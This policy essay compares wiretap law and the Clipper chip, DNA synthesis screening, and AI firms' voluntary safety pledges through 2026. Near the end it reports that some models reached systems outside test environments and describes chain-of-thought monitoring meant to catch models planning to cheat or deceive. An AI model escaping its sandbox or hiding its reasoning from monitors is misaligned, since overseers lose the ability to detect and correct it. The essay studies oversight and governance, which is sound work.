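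Both kinds worked well on old telephone lines, but mobile networks could handle only a few taps at once, and new features such as call forwarding also got in the way. Judge Tatel (2000) recounts in *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* that the FBI told Congress of 183 cases in which technological problems, mainly these two, had kept police from fully carrying out authorized surveillance.

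Nobody in Congress would sponsor the FBI's first draft of the wiretap bill, in 1992. It covered a much wider range of communications services than the bill Senator Patrick Leahy and Representative Don Edwards worked out in 1994 with the FBI, the telephone companies and some civil-liberties advocates.

### The bargain of 1994

The *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (1994), or CALEA, requires carriers to be able to isolate one customer's calls and let the government intercept only those. They must also be able to provide "call-identifying information", such as the numbers dialled, and deliver both the calls and this information to a place away from their own premises. They must do this unobtrusively, while protecting the privacy and security of everyone else's calls. Carriers had four years to comply.

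The Act barred law enforcement agencies from requiring a specific design or stopping a company from adopting a feature. A carrier could launch a service before anyone had written a standard for tapping it, although the general requirements still applied. Email and internet access fell outside the Act. So did most encryption, because a carrier had to decrypt a customer's messages only if it had supplied the encryption and held the key.

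Under a form of co-regulation, industry associations could write the technical standard themselves. The Attorney General had to consult them, along with representatives of telephone users and state utility regulators. A company that followed a published industry standard counted as complying with the law, a protection known as a safe harbour. A carrier that failed to comply risked a fine of up to $10,000 a day.

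Any agency or person who thought the standard was deficient could petition the regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), to write a better one. The FCC's version had to be cost-effective, protect communications that police had no authority to intercept, keep costs down for residential customers, encourage new technology and allow reasonable time to adopt it.

Congress also authorised $500 million to reimburse carriers. For equipment installed by 1 January 1995, the government had to either pay the reasonable cost of changes or treat the equipment as compliant until the carrier replaced or substantially upgraded it. For newer equipment, the carrier paid unless the FCC found that compliance was not reasonably achievable, in which case the government had the same choice. The government also had to pay if it wanted carriers to handle more taps at once. These terms gave the FBI a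 reason to ask only for what it needed.

### The industry standard and the FBI's punch list

After two years of proceedings and long negotiations with the FBI, the Telecommunications Industry Association published its standard, the J-Standard. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, asked the FCC to remove two features. One reported which antenna tower a mobile phone was using at the start and end of each call, which the group said would turn phones into tracking devices. The other delivered whole packets of data, so police with only a pen-register order might receive the contents of a message along with its address. The Justice Department and the FBI wanted nine more features added, which became known as the punch list.

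In 1999 the FCC kept both features that the Center had challenged. It added four items from the punch list in full and two in part, and rejected three. The four gave police:

- every digit that a caller dials after a call connects
- the numbers of everyone on a conference call, and when each person joined, left or went on hold
- the signals a customer sends by using features such as call forwarding
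- the signals the network sends to the customer's phone, such as busy tones and message alerts.

The Center then joined two telephone trade associations in suing the FCC, and three other civil-liberties groups also sued. In August 2000 the appeals court threw out the four additions. Tatel, who wrote the opinion, said the FCC had never explained how so many kinds of signal could count as call-identifying information. The J-Standard had defined the term by telephone numbers, and the FCC had found nothing wrong with that definition. Letting the FCC change the standard anyway would have weakened the role Congress had given industry.

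The FCC had also failed to justify the cost. Estimates for the J-Standard alone ran as high as $4 billion. The FCC relied on figures from five software suppliers, who expected to earn $916 million from the J-Standard and $414 million from the punch list. The punch list therefore added about 45 per cent to the cost. The FCC called this increase "not so exorbitant" but could not tell the judges what increase would be exorbitant. The $500 million from Congress would have covered about 38 per cent of the suppliers' total, and the FCC admitted that this total left out some of the carriers' costs. Carriers and their customers therefore probably bore most of the expense.

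Digits dialled after a call connects raised a privacy problem because they include bank account numbers, voicemail passwords and prescription numbers. The FCC's lawyer told the court that the agency had addressed privacy with "a little bit of hand wringing and worrying". The judges upheld the tower-location feature, partly because the FCC and the Justice Department both accepted that police needed more than a pen-register order to use it. The FCC had also rejected a New York Police Department request to pinpoint phones throughout a call. The judges also upheld the packet-data feature.

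After the court's ruling, the FCC reconsidered the four features and in 2002 restored them all, with fuller reasons. In 2005 it extended CALEA to broadband providers and some internet telephone services, relying on a clause about services that replace a substantial part of local telephone service. An appeals court upheld the extension in 2006. The right to petition and sue had forced the government to explain its decisions, but it did not preserve the 1994 compromise on internet access.

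### How the Clipper chip was meant to work

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A digital key is a string of ones and zeros, or bits. An eavesdropper who finds no shortcut has to try every possible key, and each extra bit doubles the number to try.

Key escrow means leaving a copy of an encryption key with a third party, who releases it only under agreed conditions. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) explains how the Clinton administration planned to do this for telephones. Every Clipper chip would have its own permanent key. The government would split a copy of the key into two parts and give one to an agency in the Commerce Department and the other to an agency in the Treasury, so that neither agency could use the key alone.

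Each call would have its own temporary key. The chip would transmit its serial number and an encrypted copy of that key along with the call. Police who encountered an encrypted call on a wiretap would read the serial number and take it, with their court authorisation, to both agencies. They could then combine the two parts to unlock the temporary key and hear both sides of the conversation.

The chip offered strong protection against anyone else. Its keys had 80 bits, compared with 56 for the Data Encryption Standard (DES), an established method, so an eavesdropper would have had about 17 million times as many keys to try.

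The administration had considered leaving the market alone or promoting weak encryption, but it chose strong encryption with escrow. It hoped this would satisfy most customers and shrink the market for encryption that police could not unlock. Clipper became a federal standard in February 1994, but neither federal agencies nor private buyers had to use it.

### Who was consulted, and who objected

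The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, developed the standard, and the government classified its encryption method. Several outside experts with security clearances reviewed the method with limited time and resources, and reported finding no shortcut for breaking it. The White House announced the chip in April 1993, before an advisory board held meetings to hear public views in July, August and September.

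The administration reaffirmed its key escrow plan in February 1994. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, told senators that officials were reviewing how to carry it out and considering changes such as escrow agents outside the cabinet departments. But NIST said they were not re-examining the commitment to key escrow itself. Companies and civil-liberties groups could influence the details of a decision the government had already made.

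Critics argued that criminals would avoid the chip, that foreign customers would not buy equipment to which Washington held the keys, and that officials could abuse their access. *Quote of the day* (Huffman, 2008) reproduces these objections from a magazine article of the time. Stephen Walker, of the computer security company Trusted Information Systems, opposed the plan in testimony to Congress. Walker (1994) complained that US export controls were rigid while other countries could easily export encryption products. He did not oppose every form of escrow, though, and presented a software version at a NIST workshop. Some firms might have accepted a different design if the government had asked them before choosing one.

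The public also opposed the Clipper chip. Time (1994) reported a poll of 1,000 Americans in which two thirds thought the privacy of telephone calls mattered more than preserving wiretaps. When the pollsters told people about the chip, 80 per cent opposed it, though this may partly reflect how the pollsters described it. Public hostility cannot by itself explain why only the chip failed, because the preference for privacy over wiretaps counts just as much against the wiretap law, which Congress passed within eight months.

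In 1994 a researcher published a flaw in Clipper, which further undermined the scheme. By July, according to MIT OpenCourseWare (2005), the administration was moving away from the chip and towards key escrow in software. By early 1996 AT&T had sold only 10,000 to 15,000 of its secure telephones, including models without the chip. Most buyers of the Clipper-only model were government customers.

### Export controls and the 1996 report

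The government could still restrict exports. It had once negotiated such restrictions fairly well, according to *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND. In the 1970s the NSA tried to stop public funding of encryption research and to use arms-export rules to limit its spread. After a scandal and hearings in Congress, it began talks with academics in 1979. The academics accepted some national-security review of their research, and the NSA accepted limits on that review. The agreement broke down as banks and software companies came to need encryption and felt excluded from decisions about it.

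By the mid-1990s American companies could easily export software with 40-bit encryption keys, but stronger products faced much tighter controls. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possible values as a 40-bit key. Many companies wanted to sell one product everywhere, so the export rules in effect also limited the strength of the encryption they sold at home.

In 1995 the administration offered to allow 64-bit keys if the software was "properly escrowed". Its draft conditions set detailed limits on the software's design. The software could not encrypt until an approved escrow agent held the user's key, could not communicate with products whose escrow feature had been disabled, and could not encrypt a message several times to get around the limit on key length.

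The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, published its report the next year. Thirteen of the sixteen committee members had clearance to see classified material, and they concluded that the country could debate encryption policy reasonably without that material. This undercut officials who relied on secret information to win the argument. The council recommended that no law bar any form of encryption within the United States and that Congress and the executive make policy through open public discussion. It also wanted the government to let companies export 56-bit products easily, and to relax export controls gradually while keeping some of them.

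The committee thought that the government should try key escrow for its own communications before promoting it aggressively to others. Nobody had run escrow on a large scale or shown that it would solve the most serious problems police faced. The committee accepted that encryption would impair some investigations. It suggested, among other things, encrypting mobile calls only between the handset and the ground station. This would stop casual eavesdroppers, but police with a warrant could still tap the call inside the telephone network.

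The administration moved most commercial encryption off the munitions list at the end of 1996. In January 2000 it allowed companies to export retail products with keys of any length after a technical review. Vermeer attributes the collapse of the controls partly to legislation and to court cases about free speech. He thinks that the controls probably slowed the spread of strong encryption but did not keep it from determined users, and that American software firms lost sales abroad. Some products kept the weak "export-grade" option for years afterwards, and it was still causing security alerts in 2015.

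### Why one became law and the other did not

The wiretap law was developed through a better process than the Clipper chip. The FBI documented the cases it wanted to solve, Congress narrowed the proposal until the main parties could accept it, and companies kept control of the technical details. The government presented Clipper as a finished design with a secret component. A more popular version of the chip would have faced the same competition from products without escrow, so poor consultation is probably not the main reason it failed.

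Anyone who disliked Clipper could buy something else. AT&T itself sold versions of the same telephone without the chip, and people could run encryption software on ordinary computers. Reason's *Confronting a Crisis* reports that even William Perry, then deputy secretary of defense, said in October 1993 that the government had no ability to control computers sold on the mass market. Under CALEA, telephone customers had fewer options because every carrier had to meet the same requirements. The law's sponsors got an agreement partly by leaving out most encryption and internet services, which were the hardest subject to settle and the one where substitutes were easiest to find.

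Foreign competition made the difference greater. A US carrier could comply with CALEA without losing local customers to a foreign network, but a US software company that built escrow into its products would have competed abroad against firms that offered encryption without it. Government payments also made CALEA easier for carriers to accept, particularly for equipment they already owned. A subsidy to manufacturers would not have solved Clipper's main problem, because it would not have persuaded customers to let the government keep a key.

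### RAND's comparison with AI

Vermeer uses encryption as a warning for AI, and compares it with three other technologies. His main ratings are as follows.

| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Security or safety risks** | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Dual use** | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| **High barriers to developing it** | Yes | Decreasing | No | No |
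| **Physical assets that can be controlled** | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Vermeer uses "dual use" to mean civilian and military use, and rates genetic engineering "no" on it based on biotechnology policy at the time of Asilomar. The internet's "no" for risk likewise describes its early years.

Vermeer argues that the right way to govern AI depends on how it develops. If dangerous AI needs great resources and physical equipment that can be monitored, governments could borrow from nuclear treaties and inspections. If AI poses little risk, private bodies could set standards as they do for the internet. If AI is both dangerous and easy to build, he prefers something like the scientific consensus behind the early rules on genetic engineering, and warns against the aggressive controls that governments tried on encryption.

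He does not discuss CALEA, but it supports his point about physical assets. The government could enforce a rule on switches owned by a limited number of carriers, but it could not make buyers choose a particular chip. AI resembles both cases. Training a frontier model currently takes a lot of specialised hardware, which inspectors could find. But once a developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), anyone can copy them, as with encryption software. A limit on training is therefore likely to be easier to enforce than one on models already in circulation.

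### The intrusions of 2024

In late 2024 US officials disclosed that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into several American telecommunications companies. The FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said the hackers had stolen customers' call records, copied information that was subject to court-ordered requests from law enforcement, and intercepted the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. Press reports said the hackers had reached systems that carriers used for wiretaps.

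The National Research Council had warned of a similar danger in key escrow. Building in access for police creates a weakness that other people can use if the procedures protecting it fail. Susan Landau, a security researcher and long-standing critic of such requirements, argued after the intrusions that CALEA had created this risk. The public evidence supports part of her argument, since a system that gathers intercepted calls and the names of surveillance targets is valuable to a foreign spy. But the evidence does not show that the hackers first got in through the wiretap systems, and carriers would have kept call records for billing even without the Act.

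In December 2024 CISA advised senior officials and politicians to use end-to-end encryption, which leaves the keys with the people communicating, so a carrier cannot read their messages. The Clipper plan had been meant to discourage products with this kind of encryption.

CALEA did include a security rule, which required carriers to ensure that nobody could activate an interception on their premises without lawful authority and the direct involvement of a carrier employee. In January 2025 the FCC ruled that the rule also required carriers to protect their networks from intruders. The industry objected, and in November the FCC withdrew the ruling, relying instead on security improvements carriers had voluntarily agreed to make.

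## Screening of synthetic DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order have had a voluntary security standard since 2009. A customer sends a genetic sequence as a text file, and the company makes and ships the molecule. Some sequences belong to dangerous viruses, so several of the largest companies agreed to check every order and refuse suspicious ones. The agreement has lasted, but by 2026 companies that followed it were asking Congress to make the checks compulsory, because competitors could save money by skipping them.

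### What the companies sell and what they check

DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, called nucleotides, whose order carries genetic information. Laboratories buy DNA to develop vaccines, study diseases and engineer microbes. *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025), from EBRC, an American consortium of engineering biologists, says that short pieces can arrive within 24 hours in many parts of the world, and gene-length pieces in about a week. Some laboratories instead own a benchtop synthesiser, a machine that makes DNA on the premises.

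Before companies sold synthetic DNA, anyone who wanted the genes of a deadly virus needed a physical sample. *The Biorisk Question*, an essay from the biotechnology company Asimov, notes that laboratories usually guarded such samples well, whereas a synthesis company needs only a data file. The genetic sequence of smallpox is public. Making a working virus from DNA still takes skill, but scientists have known for more than twenty years that it is possible.

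A company screens both the sequence and the customer. Software compares the order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, an employee checks who the customer is, where they work and what they want the DNA for, and then decides whether to fill the order.

Screening mainly restricts who can buy certain DNA, so it is closer to a use limit than to a design limit. Benchtop DNA synthesis machines are an exception, because a rule can require manufacturers to build them so that they won't run unscreened jobs.

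### Two industry codes and a government guideline

In 2006 a reporter for The Guardian ordered a piece of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a London flat, as EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) recounts. That December a federal advisory board recommended that all suppliers screen orders uniformly.

Companies were already organising. *Double-Edged DNA*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes an early consortium that faded away because it depended on volunteers, but by then companies had a way to report suspicious orders to the FBI. Five German companies formed another group in April 2007. At a workshop in Munich a year later, its members agreed not to compete on biosecurity and to share the work of building a screening system.

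Companies disagreed about how thorough the standard should be. In 2009 two firms, DNA2.0 and Geneart, proposed that software alone compare orders with a fixed list of dangerous genes, which would have been fast and cheap. The German group wanted a human expert to examine close matches, and published its own code on 3 November. Sixteen days later DNA2.0, Geneart and three other firms launched a rival protocol, which they announced in the International Gene Synthesis Consortium's *World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*. Members had to check their customers and compare every complete order with both a shared database of regulated pathogens and at least one general reference database.

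The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published draft guidance eight days after that. It took comments for 60 days, received 22 responses and issued the final text as *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010). Suppliers faced no penalty for ignoring the guidance, which focused on pathogens and toxins that the government already restricted. HHS acknowledged that other sequences could be dangerous, but thought a complete list was not yet feasible.

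### What screening costs a careful firm

Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told KPBS (2019) that the price of genes keeps falling while the cost of screening is more or less fixed. Software can handle most orders, but a near match takes up the time of a highly paid employee. At a hypothetical average of $10 an order, screening would add 2 per cent to the price of a $500 gene and 10 per cent to the price of a $100 gene. JCVI, a genomics research institute, predicted in 2015 that falling prices and foreign rivals that might not screen would make the guidance increasingly burdensome for American firms.

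Firms that screen orders also lose sales. Gammack, who heads a DNA company, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away. A competitor that skips the checks may win that order. This is a free-rider problem, because every supplier benefits if the public trusts the industry, including those that do nothing to earn that trust.

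The consortium's five founders claimed about 80 per cent of the world's gene-synthesis capacity, which would have left a fifth outside the protocol. By 2022 the consortium had 23 members, but it still claimed about 80 per cent in a later update to the protocol, according to SynBioBeta. If both shares are right, capacity outside the consortium grew about as fast as capacity inside it. But both come from the companies, and capacity is a poor measure of safety because a buyer with bad intentions needs only one careless supplier.

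### Tests of the system

There is little evidence on whether companies comply with the protocol. The Guardian's order was a single purchase, made before the protocol existed. Companies must demonstrate that they can screen orders before they join the consortium, but EBRC found in 2022 that nobody required them to demonstrate this again. A member could therefore let its screening lapse without the others finding out.

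Researchers at MIT later ran a larger test with the FBI's knowledge. They ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and reported in 2024 that 36 had shipped them. This is strong evidence that a determined buyer could get around screening. It is weaker evidence about whether suppliers complied, because the researchers could not easily distinguish a supplier that never screened from one whose software missed the disguise.

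Even much better screening would leave gaps. Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds biosecurity work, wants more than 80 per cent of companies to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90 per cent of providers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues, 2026). If the second target applies to the companies that screen, meeting both targets would mean that about 72 per cent of all companies would catch a dangerous order. Someone who tried five companies at random would still have about an 81 per cent chance of finding one that missed it (1 − 0.72⁵). So a company that refuses an order also needs to report it quickly, before the buyer tries other suppliers.

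Sentinel also aims to keep bad actors from learning which suppliers might let an order through. That is sensible, but it makes a voluntary standard harder to enforce. Customers and journalists can't shame a careless company if the test results are secret, so an inspector with access to them has to enforce the standard.

### Repairing the software in 2025

In October 2025 a team led by researchers at Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI could help dangerous proteins escape screening. The team used AI design tools to rewrite the sequences of known harmful proteins while trying to preserve their function. Screening software, which looks for resemblance to known threats, missed some of the new versions. The team worked only on computers and, as the Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* points out, did not show that the redesigned proteins would be dangerous.

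The researchers told the US government and the makers of screening software about their findings before publishing, much as security researchers give a software company time to fix a flaw. The makers released fixes before the paper appeared, and the updated tools caught about 97 per cent of the versions judged most likely to work. The researchers also left sensitive data and methods out of the paper and gave them to a non-profit biosecurity organisation, which decides who may see them.

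Voluntary cooperation worked well here. A handful of organisations make most of the software, and they had an obvious interest in fixing it. But the fix didn't help with suppliers that don't screen orders or don't install updates.

### Screening as a condition of federal money

Gronvall had suggested in 2019 that the government require federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that follow the screening guidelines. Screening would then help a company win customers. The National Institutes of Health had used its grants in the same way to enforce the recombinant DNA rules.

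In October 2023, HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023) extended earlier recommendations to everyone involved in the trade, including customers, resellers and the makers of benchtop synthesis machines. The same month, President Biden ordered agencies to make screening a condition of research funding, and the White House science office issued a framework for this in 2024. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*, federally funded researchers would probably have to check that their supplier complied from 26 April 2025. Under the framework, suppliers attested to their own compliance and chose their own screening software.

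Nine days after that date, President Trump ordered his officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. They finished 15 months late. In the meantime, companies had to prepare for a stricter standard, due on 13 October 2026, under a framework that the government had promised to replace. The new standard would have required them to catch sequences with dangerous functions, even if those sequences did not resemble anything on a government list. Eleven days before the standard was due, Ram (2026) noted in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had still not issued its promised guidance on how to do this.

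The replacement policy came on 5 November 2026 and takes full effect in October 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that campaigns for a broader law, sets out its terms in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, report flagged orders, keep records for at least eight years, and run every order of 50 or more nucleotides through screening software that NIST, the federal standards agency, has verified. NIST will also test suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them.

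The policy requires benchtop synthesisers to be designed to refuse any job that verified software has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. The penalties are much heavier than before. A violator can lose funding immediately and be barred from further funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

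Biosecurity experts welcomed the policy but found several gaps, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT objected that the rule leaves out short pieces of DNA, which a buyer could order from several suppliers, and that it covers only federally funded researchers. Gronvall pointed out that the design limit applies only to new machines. Manufacturers may offer to buy back or exchange old ones, but they don't have to. Drew Endy of Stanford University doubted that NIST would get enough money to do its part on time.

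### The campaign for a law

A supplier with only private customers can still ignore the federal policy, and a later president can rewrite it. Congress could change this by passing a law. In January 2026 Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which would require the Commerce Department to write binding rules. The Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* explains that the bill would cover every supplier that sells to American customers and would require audits and adversarial tests. Members of both parties have also introduced a House bill, which ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes as narrower. Neither bill had become law by mid-November 2026. A California bill, AB 1864, would set similar requirements within the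 state, but Gammack thinks a patchwork of state rules would be hard to administer and easy to avoid.

Major American synthesis companies have endorsed a law covering the whole US market. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind joined the campaign in June 2026, signing an open letter that asked Congress to make screening compulsory. Their worry was justified, since AI systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures. But the rule would place little burden on AI companies, because DNA suppliers would do most of the work.

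The DNA companies also have a commercial interest in the Senate bill. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) supports the bill and says that many leading firms already meet its standards. Those firms would pay little extra, while their cheaper rivals would have to start paying for screening. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture among the risks. A law could, for instance, demand paperwork that only large companies can afford. But self-interest doesn't make the companies wrong about the loophole, and free screening software lowers the cost for small suppliers. Having NIST set the tests, as the November policy does, is a reasonable safeguard against rules that suit only the big firms.

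The UK published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission included mandatory screening in its proposed Biotech Act, which the European Parliament and the member states' governments must approve. ChinaTalk estimates that about 34 per cent of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, so a buyer refused in America or Europe may be able to order elsewhere. Hopkins thinks that American rules could spread anyway, because foreign suppliers want American customers. This gives suppliers that don't sell to the United States little reason to screen.

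Paul Berg came to think that another Asilomar would fail on questions involving economic self-interest. The DNA companies did better than he would have predicted. They agreed on a screening method within four years of the smallpox order, and many have kept paying for it. They cooperated most easily when each firm gained by taking part, as with a shared database or a software repair. They did much less to check on one another. As late as 2022, the consortium did not make its members retake the entrance test, though it could have done so without Congress.

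## AI developers' voluntary pledges, 2023–2026

AI developers, like the DNA companies, started with promises that no law enforced. Between July 2023 and September 2026 they made joint pledges to two American presidents and at an international summit in Seoul, and several published safety frameworks of their own. They mostly promised testing, reporting and, later, audits. The strictest limit on design was a promise to stop building any model that a company could not make safe. Anthropic, the first company to make that promise, withdrew it in February 2026.

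### The White House commitments of July 2023

On 21 July 2023, seven companies sent senior executives to the White House and endorsed eight voluntary commitments that President Biden's administration had brokered. The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined in September, and Apple joined the following summer. No scientific body or public-interest group was a party to the commitments.

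Most of the commitments concerned company procedures. The companies pledged to have staff and outsiders try to make models misbehave before release, to share information about risks, to report publicly on the models' capabilities and limits, and to reward people who found flaws. They also pledged to guard the weights of unreleased models against theft, which protects a model without changing its design.

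The one clear design limit was the companies' promise to develop watermarks or similar methods so that people could tell when AI had made a picture or a recording. The promise did not cover text, the main output of chatbots at the time. The commitments had no deadline and applied only to models more powerful than those already available.

### Seoul and the companies' own frameworks

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, at a summit hosted by the United Kingdom and South Korea. The signatories were more international than in 2023 and included Zhipu AI from China, Mistral from France, Samsung from South Korea and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. Governments and companies again agreed on the text between themselves.

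Each company promised to define thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable and to publish, before the next summit in February 2025, a framework for staying below them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below its threshold. The pledge therefore limited the capability of models, but each company chose its own threshold and could later change it.

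Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. These frameworks set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and list the safeguards the company must add at each one, such as tighter security for the model weights or filters on the model's answers. The company runs the tests, interprets the results and decides whether the safeguards are good enough. In 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

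METR, an independent testing organisation, counted twelve companies with published safety frameworks in early 2025. Twenty had signed the Seoul commitments by then, so two in five had not kept the simplest of them, which was to publish a framework.

### How well companies kept their word

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments of 2023 into a detailed rubric and scored all sixteen companies on what each had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was a little over 50 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

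This method measures openness as much as conduct. A company may guard its weights well and have good reasons not to explain how, so a zero doesn't prove that it broke its promise. Some signatories, such as Adobe, were not building frontier models and had less to report. Still, the companies made these promises to reassure the public, and a safeguard that people can't check gives them little reassurance.

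Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model to the public in March 2025 and published the accompanying safety document weeks later. In August, sixty British politicians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google had called the March release experimental, and nobody had the authority to decide whether the commitments covered it.

Anthropic's 2023 policy committed the company to pause training whenever its models' abilities outpaced its safeguards. A new version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this commitment. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy centers on safety roadmaps and risk reports, so Anthropic in effect replaced a limit on how it builds AI with procedural requirements.

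Anthropic's change makes sense for a company that expects its rivals to race, but it removes the limit when the public most needs one. A developer with a comfortable lead can be careful even without a limit, while one level with its rivals is under pressure to cut corners. Because Anthropic made the change openly, a study that scored companies against their current policies would not count it as a breach, and so would miss one of the main ways a voluntary limit can fail.

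### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order titled "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". Among other measures, it called for a voluntary arrangement under which companies would let the government examine their most advanced models before release (EY, *Trump administration executive action alert*, 2026).

Industry objections had already weakened the plan. A draft that Politico published on 22 May proposed 90 days of access for review. PPC Land, citing the consultant Craig McDonogh, reports that Trump put off signing the order after objections from industry figures, including the venture capitalist David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. The final order came eleven days after the draft was published and asked for only about a month, as Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*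 (2026) noted.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the result. Fortune (2026) quoted Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, as saying that safety frameworks should come from democratic institutions with "broad stakeholder input". In early August the White House reviewed the finished testing framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

The White House AI framework sets no limits on how AI systems are built. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that companies may submit a model up to 30 days before release, so the government can expect no longer than that to review it. Officials who dislike what they find can't make the company change the model. The framework's threshold is classified, so it is hard for outsiders to tell when a company should have submitted a model and didn't.

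### The White House accord of September 2026

Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, names the executives: Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai, xAI's Elon Musk, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia. All of their companies except xAI had also signed the commitments of 2023. The text fills a single page and describes four layers of control:

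- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that they do not hack or gain access to technical systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
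- An independent committee of the board oversees the arrangement and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor.

Three of these layers are commitments to follow a process. The clause on hacking comes closest to a design limit because it names something a model must not do. The signatories had a recent reason to include it, since Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed tests in which their models reached systems outside the test environment. But they gave no standard for deciding whether a model is safe enough in this respect, and what counts as "unintended" depends largely on the company's own account of what it intended.

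The accord also leaves each company to arrange its own audit. Business Standard points out that it creates no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, so two companies could both pass after very different examinations. As signed, it had no deadline for hiring an auditor and no penalty for not hiring one. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces a post in which Zuckerberg called it a significant step that the head of every major American lab had accepted several layers of audits and reviews. He said this should give people more confidence in the technology. The signatories said they would carry out these measures whether or not a law required them, and that it might make sense to turn them into law over time. The administration preferred voluntary measures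 on principle. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

Critics can object that the companies gave up very little. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that many developers already had internal safety teams, and describes the accord as a turn towards lighter regulation after the June order. Illinois, by contrast, had required safety audits by law. The external audit is the most valuable of the four layers, because the companies had mostly judged their own safeguards until then. It is less valuable if the company chooses the auditor and the findings go only to its board.

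On 3 December officials met the six companies and announced deadlines for carrying out the accord, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 December 2026 each company was to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it was to have minimum internal standards, and it would "aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance. The deadlines fix one of the accord's faults but do not add a common auditor or a penalty. In early December it was too soon to know whether the companies would meet them.

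On the same day, the Justice Department published guidance on how prosecutors will judge companies that use AI. Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that the guidance cites the accord but creates no new legal obligations. Prosecutors may give a company credit for a serious compliance programme even if it failed to prevent misconduct. This gives firms a modest legal reason to keep their September promises, although it helps only firms that already fear prosecution.

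### Keeping a model's reasoning readable

Researchers at rival companies have also discussed not training models in ways that make their written reasoning unreadable or misleading, a design restraint that none of these joint pledges contains. Many current models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer. A person or a second AI system can read this text, known as a chain of thought, and may catch a model that is planning to cheat or deceive.

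In July 2025 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and several other organisations published a paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They argued that a model working on a hard enough problem has to use its written reasoning as a kind of memory, so the text reveals at least part of how it reaches its answer. They also thought developers could easily lose this advantage. If training rewards only correct answers, a model may drift into shorthand that people can't read. A developer might also switch to a design in which the model reasons in strings of numbers instead of text.

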